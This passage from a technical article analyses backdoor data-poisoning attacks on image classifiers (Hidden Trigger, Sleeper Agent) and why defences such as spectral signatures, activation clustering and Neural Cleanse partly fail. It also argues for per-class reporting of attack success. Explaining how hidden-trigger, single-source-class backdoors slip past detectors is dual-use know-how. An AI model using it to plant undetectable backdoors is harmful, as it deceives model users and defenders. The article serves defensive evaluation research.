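Removing 135 of the 900 pictures at random would catch about 15 poisons per pair, or 150 in all, whereas spectral signatures caught 63. In eight pairs the poisons must have been closer to the average than many clean pictures, at least in the direction the defence measures. Even in the best case, 45 poisons remained, close to the 50 that gave an average success rate of 39.5% in the original attack.

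The single source class can't explain this failure, because these networks had only two classes and the source was the only non-target class. Saha and colleagues suggest that the poisons and the clean target pictures were too close together in feature space. If so, the hidden trigger would be the cause. Every poison started as a picture of the target class, and its features may have moved only part of the way towards those of patched source pictures.

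The frozen network may also have contributed to the failure. Tran and colleagues argue that training strengthens the features that reveal a backdoor, because they help the network predict the label. When the victim retrains only the last layer, the features from earlier layers cannot change in this way. Saha's team did not report the same test on *BadNets* poisons, which would show how much of the failure comes from hiding the trigger.

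A defence designed for feature collision might work better. Guo and colleagues describe one that uses nearest neighbours, the training pictures with the most similar features. If a picture labelled "cat" has mostly dogs as neighbours, its label is suspicious. This defence doesn't depend on the number of source classes, but it works only if the poisons' features are closer to those of ordinary dogs than to those of ordinary cats.

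### Nine defences against Sleeper Agent

Souri and colleagues tested Sleeper Agent against nine defences on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The next table shows seven of them. The success rates are for the source class only.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.27% | 92.31% |
| Mixup, which trains on blended pictures | 69.75% | 91.32% |
| STRIP | 62.68% | 92.23% |
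| Adversarial training | 52.83% | 88.63% |
| Spectral signatures | 37.17% | 89.94% |
| Activation clustering | 15.17% | 72.38% |
| Differentially private training | 13.14% | 70.00% |
| Neural Cleanse | no backdoored class flagged | not applicable |

The accuracy in the first row comes from a network trained on clean data, but the poisoned network's was nearly the same.

The other two defences try to remove a backdoor by changing the network. Adversarial neuron pruning cut the attack's success rate to 27.87%, but accuracy fell to 71.75%. A stronger setting cut the success rate to 3.35%, but accuracy fell to 16.56%, which makes the network useless. Anti-backdoor learning, which tries to make the network unlearn suspicious pictures, left the attack with a 59.51% success rate, and accuracy still fell to 64.55%.

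Spectral signatures offer the best compromise in the table, cutting the attack's success rate by more than half while lowering accuracy by about two points. The standard error of the success rate is 10 points, compared with 6 without a defence. Unless Souri's team used fewer runs to test the defence, it probably worked much better for some class pairs than for others. It also worked much better against Sleeper Agent than against Hidden Trigger, perhaps because the Sleeper Agent victim models were trained from scratch and their features could adapt to the poisons.

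Activation clustering removed more of the attack's effect, but it also lowered accuracy by 20 points. It must have discarded many useful pictures, because the poisons made up only 1% of the training set and removing them alone would hardly have lowered accuracy that much. Differentially private training similarly lowers accuracy. It limits how far any one picture can move the parameters and adds random noise to each step. This should weaken Sleeper Agent, whatever the number of source classes, because the attack selects pictures with large gradients.

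Some of the remaining 13% to 15% may be ordinary errors. A network with 70% accuracy that spread its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong classes would classify about 3% of source-class pictures as the target class even without a trigger.

### Source class or hidden trigger?

Neural Cleanse and STRIP depend on how the finished network responds to the trigger and never examine the training data, so keeping the trigger out of that data does not directly help an attacker against them. Neural Cleanse most likely failed against Sleeper Agent because the attack uses a single source class. The patch's size is unlikely to be the reason, since the patch covers 6.25% of a CIFAR-10 picture and Neural Cleanse found triggers covering up to 18% of the picture in a ten-class network for handwritten digits.

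This is an inference, because Souri and colleagues did not measure the trigger's effect on the other eight classes. Sleeper Agent uses no cover images, so its trigger may also work on some of those classes. If it worked on most of them, Neural Cleanse would have failed for another reason, such as the backdoor being too weak. STRIP's result is also ambiguous. It caught about a quarter of the triggered pictures that would otherwise have fooled the classifier, so some blends must have kept enough of the trigger's effect to produce unusually consistent predictions.

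The hidden trigger matters more directly for spectral signatures and activation clustering, because these methods search for the poisons themselves. Tang's results show that a source-specific trigger can also hide poisons from activation clustering, so both the hidden trigger and the single source class could make Sleeper Agent's poisons harder to detect. To separate the two effects, researchers could make hidden-trigger poisons for one source class and for all classes, then run the same detectors on both. The two versions would need similar success rates, since a weaker backdoor may also be harder to detect.

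### Scoring a defence class by class

Defence researchers often report one attack success rate. Abbasi and colleagues, for example, define it over the whole test set, with no breakdown by class. This can make a source-specific backdoor look harmless. In Tang's traffic-sign experiment with 1% cover images, the trigger worked on 98.0% of source-class pictures and 4.7% of the others. If each of the 42 non-target classes counts equally, the all-class rate is

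(98.0% + 41 × 4.7%) / 42 ≈ 6.9%

Wang and colleagues highlight attack success rates below 20% in their 2026 table of defence results. By that standard, a rate of 6.9% would look like a successful defence, even though the trigger still worked on nearly every picture of one class. On CIFAR-10, a trigger that always works on one class and never on the other eight non-target classes has an all-class success rate of 11.1%. With 1,000 classes, the rate is 0.1%.

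Testing only the source class can also be misleading. A defence might stop a trigger from working on dogs but not on horses, and a test on patched dog images would miss this. The Sleeper Agent results above have this limitation.

Researchers should therefore report each class's rate before and after the defence. The highest remaining rate matters most to a defender, who does not know which class an attacker will use.

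Evaluations should also report accuracy on clean pictures for each class. A defence that discarded most of the target class's training pictures might remove the backdoor by making the network almost unable to recognise that class. On CIFAR-10, this would lower overall accuracy by at most about ten points if the other classes were unaffected.

Even a complete set of rates for the original trigger may miss part of the backdoor. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) tested visible-trigger backdoors in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. They found that after a defence had reduced the original trigger's success to the level of random guessing, other patterns could still activate the backdoor more than 90% of the time.
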